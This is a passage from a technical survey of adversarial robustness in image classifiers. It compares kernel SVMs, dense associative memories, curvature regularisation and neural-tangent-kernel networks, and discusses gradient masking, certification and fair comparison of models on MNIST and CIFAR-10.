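On MNIST, with a length scale of 1, gradient descent had fooled two SVMs on about 24% of the digits. The ratio attack succeeded on 100%, with an average total change of about 18 (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1). It needed a total change of 19 to 21 to fool linear SVMs. These sizes are rough because they depend partly on the rule for choosing step lengths, but they don't suggest that the narrow RBF kernel made the model harder to fool than a linear one, and its apparent robustness was mostly gradient masking.

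On USPS, the ratio attack raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%. Han and Rubinstein traced the remaining failures to the runner-up's score, which was always negative in those cases, so lowering the ratio no longer helped the attacker. The method also cannot be used on two-class SVMs, where one score is the negative of the other. The sharp drops in the table above were therefore not checked with a stronger attack, and some of them may reflect real robustness.

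Yadav and colleagues cite Han and Rubinstein as showing that a less smooth kernel substantially increases robustness. That holds for gradient-descent attacks, but the ratio attack undermines it as a general claim. The same doubt applies to Yadav and colleagues' own finding that shorter length scales usually helped, and to the RBF SVMs of Richardson and Weiss, who chose the shortest length scale that kept accuracy high. The doubt is smaller for wide kernels, where the slope at the data is large enough to guide an attack.

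### Studies that found kernel classifiers fragile

Security researchers knew of the idea that nonlinear classifiers resist attack well before the debate about deep networks. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, the idea was becoming popular around 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tested it against evasion. They later used a gradient attack to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable. The survey concludes that resistance to an attack designed for a different system is no evidence of security against a worst-case attack.

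Biggio and colleagues studied the same task, describing each PDF file by how often about 100 keywords occurred in it. They allowed the attacker only to add keywords, since removing content can corrupt a file. They set each detector's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files. An attacker could almost always get a malicious file past a linear SVM with 5 to 10 additions. The RBF SVM took more additions to evade, and the neural network seemed much more robust than either SVM.

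The network's advantage was largely an artifact of its small gradients, which stalled the attack. Its output p is a sigmoid between 0 and 1, so its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p). If the network is 99.9% sure that a file is malicious, this factor is about 0.001, and for many files gradient descent could not start. When Biggio and colleagues added the term that pulls the attack towards legitimate files, evasion rose sharply for the network and significantly for an RBF SVM with a short length scale. The term only slowed the attack on the linear SVM, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

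So gradient masking can distort the comparison in either direction. In this experiment, the weak attack made the network look better than the SVM. An attacker who could only query the real detector did almost as well by using substitute models trained on only 100 files that the detector had labelled. Han and Rubinstein found similar transfer between RBF SVMs trained on separate sets of MNIST digits, where attacks computed on one model fooled another 65% to 72% of the time.

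Wang's 2021 master's thesis at MIT, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, most directly contradicts the claim that kernel machines are robust. Wang found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues report that the thesis tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels, and they attribute their own more favourable results to the Laplacian kernel and to proper tuning of the Gaussian one.

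Differences in the kernel and its length scale could well explain the conflict, because a Gaussian SVM with a long length scale can be almost as fragile as a linear one. Two models can also fail in similar ways without being equally easy to fool. Wang's finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that kernel machines are robust as a class than with the claim that some of them are.

### Proofs that do not depend on an attack

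A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction on an image, which a failed attack can never prove. The proportion of correctly classified images that have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and gradient masking cannot inflate it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, certified SVMs by calculating with whole ranges of inputs at once. In the two-point example, if an attacker can move x from 1 to anywhere between 1 − r and 1 + r, the first term of the score is at least exp(−gr²) and the second is at most exp(−g(2 − r)²). The score must stay positive as long as r is less than 2 − r, so the method certifies every budget below 1, which is the exact margin. This condition does not depend on g, so the flat slope that stops a gradient attack does not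 affect the proof.

Such calculations can also be too conservative. Starting from x = 1.1, the same method certifies only budgets below 1, although the true distance is 1.1, because it takes the worst case for each term separately, even though no single x produces both. To reduce this error, Ranzato and Zanella also tracked how each term depends on each pixel. The method loses further precision on a ten-class SVM, which combines the votes of 45 two-class machines, because it computes a separate worst case for each machine.

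They compared their certificates with published ones for two neural networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images:

| Max-norm budget | RBF SVM | Degree-9 polynomial SVM | Network with adversarial training | Network with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

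The largest budget is just under 8/255. The SVM figures leave out images the SVMs misclassified without any attack, which were about 3% of the full test set for the RBF kernel. The true failure rate could still be about 3% even with no failures among roughly 100 images. Still, the result is strong evidence that an RBF SVM can be both accurate and robust on MNIST at this budget.

It is much weaker evidence that the networks were less robust, because a different tool produced their certificates and a low percentage may mean only that the tool's bounds were loose. The ordinary network has certificates for 10% of the images at the largest budget, but an attacker could not necessarily fool it on the other 90%. MNIST is also an easy test at this budget, as LeNet's high accuracy on the closely related QMNIST suggests.

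Two further results show how hard it can be to tell whether a model is less robust or its robustness is only harder to prove. Ranzato and Zanella obtained fewer certificates for SVMs trained on more images, which they attributed to overfitting. But more training images usually mean more support vectors, and each support vector adds some approximation error, so the bound may have become looser. They also obtained fewer certificates on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. They acknowledge that this shows robustness is harder to prove on Fashion-MNIST, and only suggests that it is harder to achieve.

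*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reported no other known verification method for SVMs. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, have since developed a tighter one. They rewrote an RBF SVM as a network with two hidden layers. The first squares the differences between the input and each support vector, and the second applies the exponential function to the sums of these squares. This let them adapt a neural-network verification method that searches for the best provable lower bound on the score.

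Liu and colleagues tested their new method on four two-class problems, two from MNIST and two from Fashion-MNIST, with 100 test images for each data set. For linear SVMs, it certified exactly as many images as Ranzato and Zanella's method. For RBF SVMs, it certified more on every problem, and the improvement was significant on both pairs of digits. The older percentages for RBF SVMs can therefore understate their robustness. Liu and colleagues did not certify any ordinary networks, but their approach makes it possible to apply one kind of bound to both SVMs and networks, which would be fairer than comparing the output of two different tools.

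Hein and Andriushchenko came closer to a fair comparison. They trained Gaussian kernel machines and networks on MNIST with the same loss, and computed a certificate and an attack distance for each. The certificate is a lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation, and the attack distance is an upper bound. Their certificate divides the score difference between classes by the steepest slope within a surrounding ball. In the two-point example, using exact slopes, this guarantees a distance of 0.83 when g is 0.25 and 0.52 when g is 5. The narrower kernel looks safer under a gradient attack but gets the weaker guarantee, because its score drops steeply once the input leaves the flat top.

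The real certificates were too loose to show which model was more robust, but the kernel machines did better against attacks. In most of the digits that Hein and Andriushchenko illustrated, an attacker had to change the image so much to fool the kernel machine that the new label made sense, while the digits that fooled the networks were still clearly recognisable as the original. These are a few hand-picked examples, and an attack distance is only an upper bound on the true margin. However, Hein and Andriushchenko set the kernel's length scale to between about 0.35 and 1 times the average distance from a training image to its 40 nearest neighbours, so each image had others within reach of its kernel. An empty gap around the data is therefore less likely than with Han and Rubinstein's narrowest kernels.

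### How lower accuracy can pass for robustness

Even a perfect attack would not make every comparison fair, because the models may differ in clean accuracy. Suppose that model A classifies 100 images correctly. Its margin is 2 on 80 of them and 0.2 on the 20 hardest. Model B has the same margins on the 80 easy images but gets the 20 hard ones wrong. The two models then score as follows:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
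|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Average margin on correctly classified images | 1.64 | 2 |
| Attack success at a budget of 1, on correctly classified images | 20% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 1 | 80% | 80% |

Model B looks more robust on the second and third measures, although it is no harder to fool on any image, because it misclassifies its most vulnerable images before any attack and they are left out of the calculation. This affects average attack distances and any certified percentage that excludes misclassified images. In Ranzato and Zanella's experiments on the full MNIST test set, for example, misclassification excluded 7% of the images for the linear SVM and 3% for the RBF SVM.

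Robust accuracy avoids this error because it counts a misclassified image as a failure at every budget. It does not solve the deeper problem that a model may become robust by ignoring fine detail it needs for the hard images, as kernel logistic regression may have done in the experiments of Yadav and colleagues. A network might do something similar if its training favored it.

Choosing each model by its accuracy on clean validation data, as they did, does not solve the problem, because it can reject a much more robust network that is only slightly less accurate. This is a real concern because Wang's theoretical results suggest that clean and robust accuracy are more likely than not to diverge. Wang concluded that anyone who wants a robust classifier has to aim for robustness explicitly, through the choice of model family or through training.

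The bias can also favour the more accurate model. In Han and Rubinstein's ten-class MNIST experiments, an SVM with a length scale of 3.2 had a clean accuracy of 87.2%, and gradient descent fooled it 91.8% of the time. With a length scale of 1 and a smaller error penalty, accuracy rose to 94.8% and the attack's success rate fell to 24.4%. An experimenter who checked only for lost accuracy would have accepted this as a clear improvement, but the ratio attack fooled the more accurate model every time.

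### What a matched comparison needs

A fair test would train many models of each kind, varying the length scale and penalty for the SVM and the regularisation and training time for the network. It would then compare the most robust SVM with the most robust network at each level of clean accuracy. Damaging a more accurate network until it matches the SVM's accuracy would not make the comparison fair, because random errors lower accuracy without increasing robustness. To isolate the effect of the kind of function, both models should also use the same loss, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments.

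The attacks also need to be equally strong against each model, and identical attacks may not be. For each model, the experimenter should try gradient attacks on several losses, perturbations transferred from other models, and searches that start from images of another class, then keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Perturbations transferred from a model with a wider kernel are especially useful against an RBF SVM.

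The most convincing evidence that an SVM is more robust than a particular network would combine a certificate for the SVM with an attack on the network. On Fashion-MNIST, Yadav and colleagues cut LeNet's accuracy to 26.9% at a max-norm budget of 8/255, and a better attack could only lower that figure. Certifying that their Gaussian SVM correctly classifies more than 26.9% of all test images under every perturbation within that budget would prove that it is more robust than this LeNet at that budget. Yadav and colleagues did not attempt this because they considered certification difficult for kernel machines. But Ranzato and Zanella's method already handles Gaussian kernels and voting between pairs of classes, and it took at most half a second per image in their experiments.

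## Whether more nonlinearity raises or lowers robustness

Several groups of researchers have varied the nonlinearity of a classifier within one family of models. Some made their classifiers more robust by adding nonlinearity, and others by removing it. But depending on the experiment, "more nonlinear" meant a wider range of functions to choose from, a steeper activation function, a more curved loss or more linear pieces.

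### More flexible classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard argued in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for their task. They used "flexibility" to mean the range of functions that a family of classifiers can compute.

In their example, each image contains one bright line, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A person would tell the classes apart by the line's direction. A linear classifier cannot detect direction, so it has to rely on the faint difference in brightness. For 2-by-2 images with a = 0.05, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 can change the output of even the most robust linear classifier that labels all the unperturbed images correctly.

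A quadratic classifier can detect direction. If x₁ and x₂ are the pixels in the left column and x₃ and x₄ those in the right column, its score is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

This equals 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one, and the brightness shift cancels out. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make the two pixels on one diagonal equal. That takes a perturbation of length 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of a.

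Fawzi and colleagues also proved limits that hold however the classifier is trained. For a linear classifier and two equally common classes with average images μ₁ and μ₂,

average distance to the boundary ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 4MR

where R is the error rate and M is the greatest length of any image. If R is zero, this is the largest value that Tanay and Griffin's formula for a tilted boundary allows. So if the two average images are close together, every accurate linear classifier is fragile. For quadratic classifiers, the limit depends instead on the average products of pairs of pixels, which can differ greatly between classes even when the average images are the same.

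They calculated both limits for two tasks, telling 4s from 5s in MNIST and airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, after scaling every image to length 1. For accurate classifiers, the linear limits were 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. The quadratic limits, 1.4 and 0.87, were too high to be informative. The nearest training image of the other class was on average only 0.72 away for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs, and the boundary has to pass between any two correctly labeled images of different classes. The theory therefore proves that accurate linear classifiers are fragile on these tasks, but leaves open whether quadratic ones are more robust.

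The measurements are more informative. The distances below are averages over the training images:

| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

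On the digits, the more flexible SVMs were more accurate and harder to fool. Shortening the RBF kernel's length scale doubled the distance. On the photographs, all five SVMs were fragile, and the quadratic SVM made far fewer errors than the linear one but was no more robust.

The result for the narrower RBF kernel may be too favourable. An SVM with a narrow RBF kernel places a separate bump on each support vector, so its boundary may lie farther from the training images than from new ones. The gradient search used to measure the distances can also fail when the kernel is narrow, and so overstate them.

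Fawzi and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, stopping training early where necessary so that all three misclassified about 35% of the images. Adding a second layer increased robustness significantly, but adding a third helped little. Changing the number of feature maps in a one-layer network made hardly any difference. Matching the error rates makes this a fairer comparison than most, but if only the deeper networks stopped training early, their shorter training may explain part of the gain.

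A lack of flexibility is a good explanation for the linear SVM's fragility but a poor one for that of large networks, which can compute functions much like those of an RBF SVM but do not learn them. For example, making Richardson and Weiss's CNNs wider or deeper did not make them more robust.

### Steeper activation functions

A dense associative memory is a network that compares an input with learned patterns, called memories. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, varied how steeply a memory's influence grows with its match to the input. If the match is m, the memory contributes mⁿ when m is positive and nothing otherwise. The model adds up these contributions with the output for a class on and then with it off, and computes the class score from the difference between the two totals.

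This model is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, whose activation function is roughly the match raised to the power n − 1. With n = 2, this is a ReLU. Suppose one memory has a match of 1 and another has a match of 0.8. The second has 80% as much influence as the first when n = 2, but only 0.15% as much when n = 30, so at n = 30 the closest memory decides the answer almost alone.

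Krotov and Hopfield trained models with 2,000 memories on MNIST, using n = 2, 3, 20 and 30. The memories were fragments useful for recognising several digits when n was small, but most were prototypes specialised in one digit when n was large. Test error stayed between 1.4% and 1.8%, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain much of what follows.

Each attack moved an image in small steps towards the digit the model ranked second, until the image reached the decision boundary. With n = 2 or 3, the result looked like the original digit with faint speckles. With n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, which a person might also find ambiguous. The n = 30 model correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the n = 2 and n = 3 models.

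The 97% figure measures resistance to adversarial images made for another model, not robust accuracy. Those images lay just past that model's decision boundary, and such small perturbations often fail on other models. The evidence from direct attacks consists of example images rather than average distances. It still has some value, because the attack took steps of a fixed length and so could not stall merely because the gradient was small.

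When Krotov and Hopfield replaced the ReLUs in ordinary networks with higher-power activation functions, the networks became more robust, but less so than dense associative memories. They concluded that other parts of their training method also matter. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) likewise warns against extending the robustness result to every network with a high-degree activation function.

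### Why prototypes resist attack

Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, used statistical mechanics to explain the result. Thériault gives the same account in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (academic year 2024/2025). In their model, a "teacher" network generates noisy examples of a hidden pattern of 1s and −1s, and a "student" network tries to recover the pattern from the examples. An attacker starts the student at the correct pattern, except that a fraction ε of the entries are copied from one of the noisy examples.

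The examples jointly pull the student towards the correct pattern with a strength proportional to ηα(1 − ε)ᵖ⁻¹, where p plays the role of n above, α measures the number of examples, and η depends on the teacher's noise. The copied example pulls with a strength proportional to εᵖ⁻¹. The student therefore recovers the correct pattern as long as

ε < s / (1 + s), where s = (ηα)^(1/(p − 1))

If p is 4 and ηα is 8, then s is 2, and the attacker has to copy two thirds of the entries. Simulations with p = 4 and patterns of 1,024 entries agreed well with the formula. Replacing entries at random had almost no effect by comparison.

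In the formula, a higher power can make the student less robust. If ηα stays at 8 and p rises from 4 to 10, the threshold falls from 67% to 56%. More examples make the student more robust, because they all support the correct pattern while the attacker uses only one of them.

The formula applies when each example bears little resemblance to the hidden pattern. Such examples correspond to memories that are fragments of digits. When the examples closely resemble the pattern, an attacker achieves little by pulling the student towards one of them, because that example is already almost the right answer. Similarly, if every memory in a classifier looks like a whole digit, pushing an image towards a memory of a 9 makes it look like a 9. This is only an analogy for image classification, because the student does not learn its memories by gradient descent, whereas Krotov and Hopfield's models did.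 But it suggests that steep activation functions help because of the memories they lead the model to learn.

A guarantee for a related task also does not show that steepness itself improves robustness. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies how many corrupted entries a network can tolerate while recalling a stored pattern. When the network stores few patterns, the guarantee covers corruption of up to about 1/(2n) of the entries in each round of updates, which is 25% for n = 2 and 1.7% for n = 30. The bound is conservative, so the true tolerance may not fall as n increases.

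### Less curvature in the loss

The experiments that favour less nonlinearity concern how the loss behaves close to an image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first measured what adversarial training does to it. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on adversarial images. With a max-norm budget of 4/255, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
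| One gradient step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| 20 gradient steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

After the extra training, a one-step attack did almost as much damage as a 20-step attack, as expected if the loss is close to linear within the budget. Before that training, the two attacks differed by 38 percentage points, so a straight-line approximation missed much of the original network's vulnerability.

Lower curvature might have been only a side effect of adversarial training. To find out, they trained networks without adversarial images and added a penalty on

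‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the loss, z is the direction of the fast gradient sign attack and h is a short distance. This penalises changes in the gradient along the attack. With a budget of 8/255, the method raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. For a larger network, 100 gradient steps reduced accuracy only slightly more than 20 did, and a black-box attack was weaker than both, so there was no sign of severe gradient masking.

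Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured departure from linearity over the whole budget. They defined γ as the largest value of

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

over all permitted perturbations δ. It follows directly that

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ

An attacker can therefore raise the loss only if the loss is steep at the image or departs from a straight line. Qin and colleagues penalised both. With a Wide-ResNet-28-8 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, their strongest attack gave these results:

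| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| Curvature regularisation | 84.3% | 45.4% |
| Local linearisation | 86.8% | 51.1% |

The curvature result comes from their own version of the method. A previously published model trained with curvature regularisation scored only 37.6% under the same attack. All these figures date from 2018 and 2019, so they are useful for comparing these methods but not for judging current defences.

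High curvature can also make a network look robust when it is not. When Qin and colleagues trained networks against attacks of one or two gradient steps, γ was around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps. Networks trained against weak attacks often learn a jagged loss that defeats those attacks but not stronger ones. An experimenter who tested such networks only with weak attacks might conclude that nonlinearity had helped.

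### A linear loss is not a linear classifier

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as the opposite of Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are too linear. I don't think the two contradict each other, because the result concerns the loss and the claim concerns the scores.

The cross-entropy loss is never negative. If it rose steeply in one direction from a well-classified image and were nearly linear, it would have to fall just as steeply in the opposite direction, and so drop below zero. More precisely, the loss at x − δ is at least zero and at most ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) + γ, so δ · ∇ℓ(x) is at most ℓ(x) + γ. Putting this into the earlier bound gives

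ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ

If the network classifies an image correctly and confidently, ℓ(x) is close to zero. If γ is also small, the loss is nearly linear and has to be nearly flat, so it stays low for every perturbation within the budget. This fits the finding that a penalty on γ alone can be enough, although adding the slope penalty worked better on some data sets.

The loss of a fragile linear classifier is far from linear, even though the score is exactly linear. Suppose a two-class linear classifier trained with the logistic loss gives an image a score of 5, and an attack lowers the score to −5. The loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, while the gradient at the image predicts a rise of only 0.07. γ is therefore at least 4.9, and local linearisation would penalise this classifier heavily for nonlinearity.

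The penalties also change more than curvature, because a network can reduce either one by making its loss less steep. These experiments are good evidence that a loss that changes slowly and predictably near the data makes a network robust, but much weaker evidence that making the scores more linear without changing their slope would help.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* has a similar problem. It tested the linear explanation by increasing weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, which it treated as making the network less linear. Weight decay clearly affected the confidence of attacked networks, but its effect on their accuracy was inconclusive. A change in the scale of the scores could produce the same pattern. For example, halving every score of a linear classifier makes it less confident, but it remains just as linear and its predictions don't change.

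### Counting linear pieces exactly

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur found every point on the line between two images at which one of a network's ReLUs switches on or off. Each first-layer unit's input changes linearly along the line, so the point where it crosses zero is easy to calculate. These crossings divide the line into segments on which the layer's output is linear. They then repeated the calculation for the next layer within each segment, and so on through the network. The result is exact, whereas sampling points along the line could miss short segments.

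They compared the line from an image to its fast gradient sign perturbation with a line in a random direction, counting pieces per unit of distance. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in one of these sets of tests the ratios of the two counts were:

| Training method | Median ratio | Middle half of the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
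| DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

DiffAI trains a network so that a verifier can prove it robust. In the ordinary network, the attack direction typically crossed 36% more pieces than a random direction, though in about a quarter of cases it crossed no more. In the DiffAI network, the two directions typically did not differ. Both robust training methods also reduced the number of pieces overall, by up to a factor of five.

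Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. They took its basic assumption to be that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece, which is clearly false for these networks. But the explanation only needs the network's response to be approximately linear, as Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised.

A function made of many linear pieces can still be almost straight. If a score rises from 0 to 1 over 1,000 equal pieces, with slopes that alternate between 1.01 and 0.99, it never departs from a straight line by more than 0.00001. A function with only two pieces can be flat for half the distance and then rise steeply. Networks with smooth activation functions have no linear pieces, and they are not consistently more or less robust than ReLU networks. When Qin and colleagues replaced ReLUs with a smooth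 version in a Wide-ResNet-40-8, accuracy under attack rose from 46.9% to 49.8% with adversarial training but fell from 50.8% to 50.5% with TRADES.

To meet this objection, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the other pieces along the attack. The average error was over 250%. This is a more serious challenge than the piece count, but it is not decisive either. The error appears to compare whole gradients, while the change in the score along a line depends only on the part of the gradient that points along it. For example, if the gradient at the image has length 1 and points along the attack, and every later gradient adds a perpendicular part of length 2.5, the error is 250% but the score still rises in a straight line.

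A direct test would compare the actual change in the score after the attack with the change that the gradient predicts. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiment, the difference in accuracy between attacks with one gradient step and with 20 suggests that the linear approximation is far from exact for ordinary networks. But one step still reduced accuracy to 38.0%, so the approximation is good enough to find many adversarial examples. The evidence refutes the claim that networks are exactly linear near an image, but not the weaker claim that linear effects cause much of the drop in accuracy.

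### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they concern different quantities. For example, the quadratic classifier for vertical and horizontal lines needs nonlinearity to recognise the right feature, but its score does not curve along the shortest path to the boundary. After an attack moves the input a distance t along that path, the score is 1 − √2t. The brightness classifier's score also falls linearly, as 0.1 − t. The quadratic classifier is harder to fool because its score starts much higher relative to its slope, which is possible only because it can multiply pixels together.

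Krotov and Hopfield's prototypes may work in a similar way. A steep activation function changes what the model compares an image with, whereas curvature regularisation changes how quickly the loss changes when the image is altered slightly. A model could store prototypes as its memories and also have a loss that changes slowly near the data.

These results suggest that no single quantity, such as the number of linear pieces, determines robustness. Robust training reduced the number of pieces, while Fawzi and colleagues gained robustness by adding a layer, which allows a network to have more of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both. Curvature does not have a simple effect either. Yu and colleagues found that activation functions with too much or too little curvature reduced robustness,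 and Yadav and colleagues found that smoother kernels were often less robust in ridge regression.

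## Networks that behave as kernels, and kernels that use learned features

Changing the nonlinearity of a network or an SVM leaves most other differences between them in place, but hybrids of the two can change some of these too. A very wide network can train with fixed features and a convex loss, as a kernel machine does, and an SVM can use features from a trained network. If the wide network is still fragile, fixed features and convex training are not enough to make a model robust.

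### From a wide network to a kernel machine

Let f(x; w) be a network's score for an image x when its weights are w, and let w₀ be the starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇_w f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient here is taken over the weights, not the pixels. It lists how fast the score would change if each weight increased, and it depends on x, so it can serve as a feature vector with one entry per weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the image, just as an RBF SVM is. The inner product of two such feature vectors is the neural tangent kernel:

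Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x; w₀) · ∇_w f(x′; w₀)

A network with m hidden units shows why width matters. Suppose its score is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ ReLU(wₛ · x)

where each aₛ is fixed at 1 or −1 and the weights in each wₛ start as independent standard normal numbers. For an image of length 1 that turns on half the units, training can change the score by 1 by moving each active unit's weight vector by only 2/√m. With 10,000 units and 784 pixels, that is a movement of 0.02 in a vector whose starting length is about 28. Very few ReLUs switch on or off, so the features hardly change. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

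Let u be the list of scores on the training images, Y their labels, and K the matrix of kernel values between them. Gradient descent on the squared loss, with very small steps and learning rate η, changes the scores at the rate

du/dt = −ηK(u − Y)

An error on one image therefore changes the score of another in proportion to their similarity. If all scores start at zero, the solution for any image x is

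f_t(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training images. After long training the exponential vanishes and leaves k(x)ᵀK⁻¹Y, which is kernel ridge regression without the penalty.

For the network above, each unit contributes x · x′/m to the kernel if both images turn it on. If θ is the angle between the images, a random unit is on for both with probability (π − θ)/2π, so

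Θ(x, x′) = x · x′ (π − θ)/2π

Under this kernel, doubling the brightness of x doubles its similarity to every training image. The wide network has fixed features, like an SVM, but because the kernel's values do not decay with distance, it lacks the locality of an RBF kernel.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts this "lazy" regime with a "rich" one, in which the features change and the kernel evolves towards the function the network is learning. The starting weights, learning rate and width determine which regime a very wide network is in.

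### Attacks computed before training

The formula for f_t(x) contains no trained weights. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training data can therefore calculate a fast gradient sign attack before anyone trains the network, as Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) showed in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* For labels y of −1 and 1, the perturbation is

δ = −yε · sign(∇ₓ f_t(x))

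The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units, trained on the ten MNIST digits and on cars and planes from CIFAR-10. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs. Attacks computed from the kernel were about as effective as those computed from the network's own gradients, and both eventually reduced accuracy to 0%.

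Gradient masking cannot explain this result, since the attacks succeeded. The networks were fragile even though their features barely changed and their training problem was nearly convex. Tsilivis and Kempe trained them with squared error, so fragility does not require cross-entropy either.

The kernel may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks with different random starting weights had nearly the same loss gradients, all close to the kernel's. If separately trained networks approximate the same kernel machine, a perturbation that fools one should fool the others. The evidence covers only networks of one architecture, but attacks often also transfer between architectures.

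### Why longer training can make a fixed kernel fragile

Each eigenvector vᵢ of the matrix K, with eigenvalue λᵢ, is a pattern of scores over the training images. By time t, training has fitted a share 1 − e^(−ηλᵢt) of pattern i. If one eigenvalue is 100 times another, then when training has fitted 99% of the pattern with the larger eigenvalue, it has fitted less than 5% of the other.

Tsilivis and Kempe turned each pattern into a separate feature and measured how well it predicted the class, with and without an attack. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many with smaller eigenvalues were useful but easy to disturb, and looked like noise. Training learns the features with larger eigenvalues first, so it picks up robust features early and adds fragile ones later.

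The norm of the fitted function gives one reason to expect this. After complete training, its square is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ (vᵢ · Y)² / λᵢ

so a pattern with a small eigenvalue adds far more to the norm than an equally strong pattern with a large one. A larger norm weakens the guarantee on how slowly the score can change.

When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the most robust features, their classifier of cars and planes became somewhat more robust, but on the ten digits they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness.

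Recent theory supports the role of training time. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied networks that predict a number from noisy examples. They measured the average squared error when an attacker can move each test input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. For a true function with smoothness s, d inputs and n training examples, they proved that the best achievable worst-case error is proportional to

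r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The first term reflects how much the true function can vary within the attacker's reach, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from limited data. A tangent-kernel network achieves this rate if training stops at the right time. With the same kernel, loss and data, the error under attack diverges if training continues until the network fits the noisy labels exactly.

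Hou and colleagues also analysed a "spiky" kernel. The average error of its fitted function goes to zero with more data, but its error under attack becomes infinite after a finite training time. The spikes resemble the pockets of the 2013 hypothesis. These results concern regression with a fixed number of inputs, so they do not give a stopping time for an image classifier. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for lazy two-layer networks, but under assumptions that, according to Hou and colleagues, effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

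### Weights that stay near their starting values

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved a broader result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They scaled every input to length 1 and called a network lazy if no hidden unit's weight vector had moved more than C/√m from its starting value, where C is a constant. For any given input, with high probability over the starting weights, one gradient step of length proportional to 1/√d flips the prediction of every such network, however it was trained. A corollary is that the error under attack is at least 90% for any distribution of inputs of length 1.

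In the proof, the score is typically about 1 in size, while its gradient has length at least √d/4 and changes little over the step. The attacker can therefore cancel the score by moving the input a distance of only order 1/√d. For a 28-by-28 image, √d is 28.

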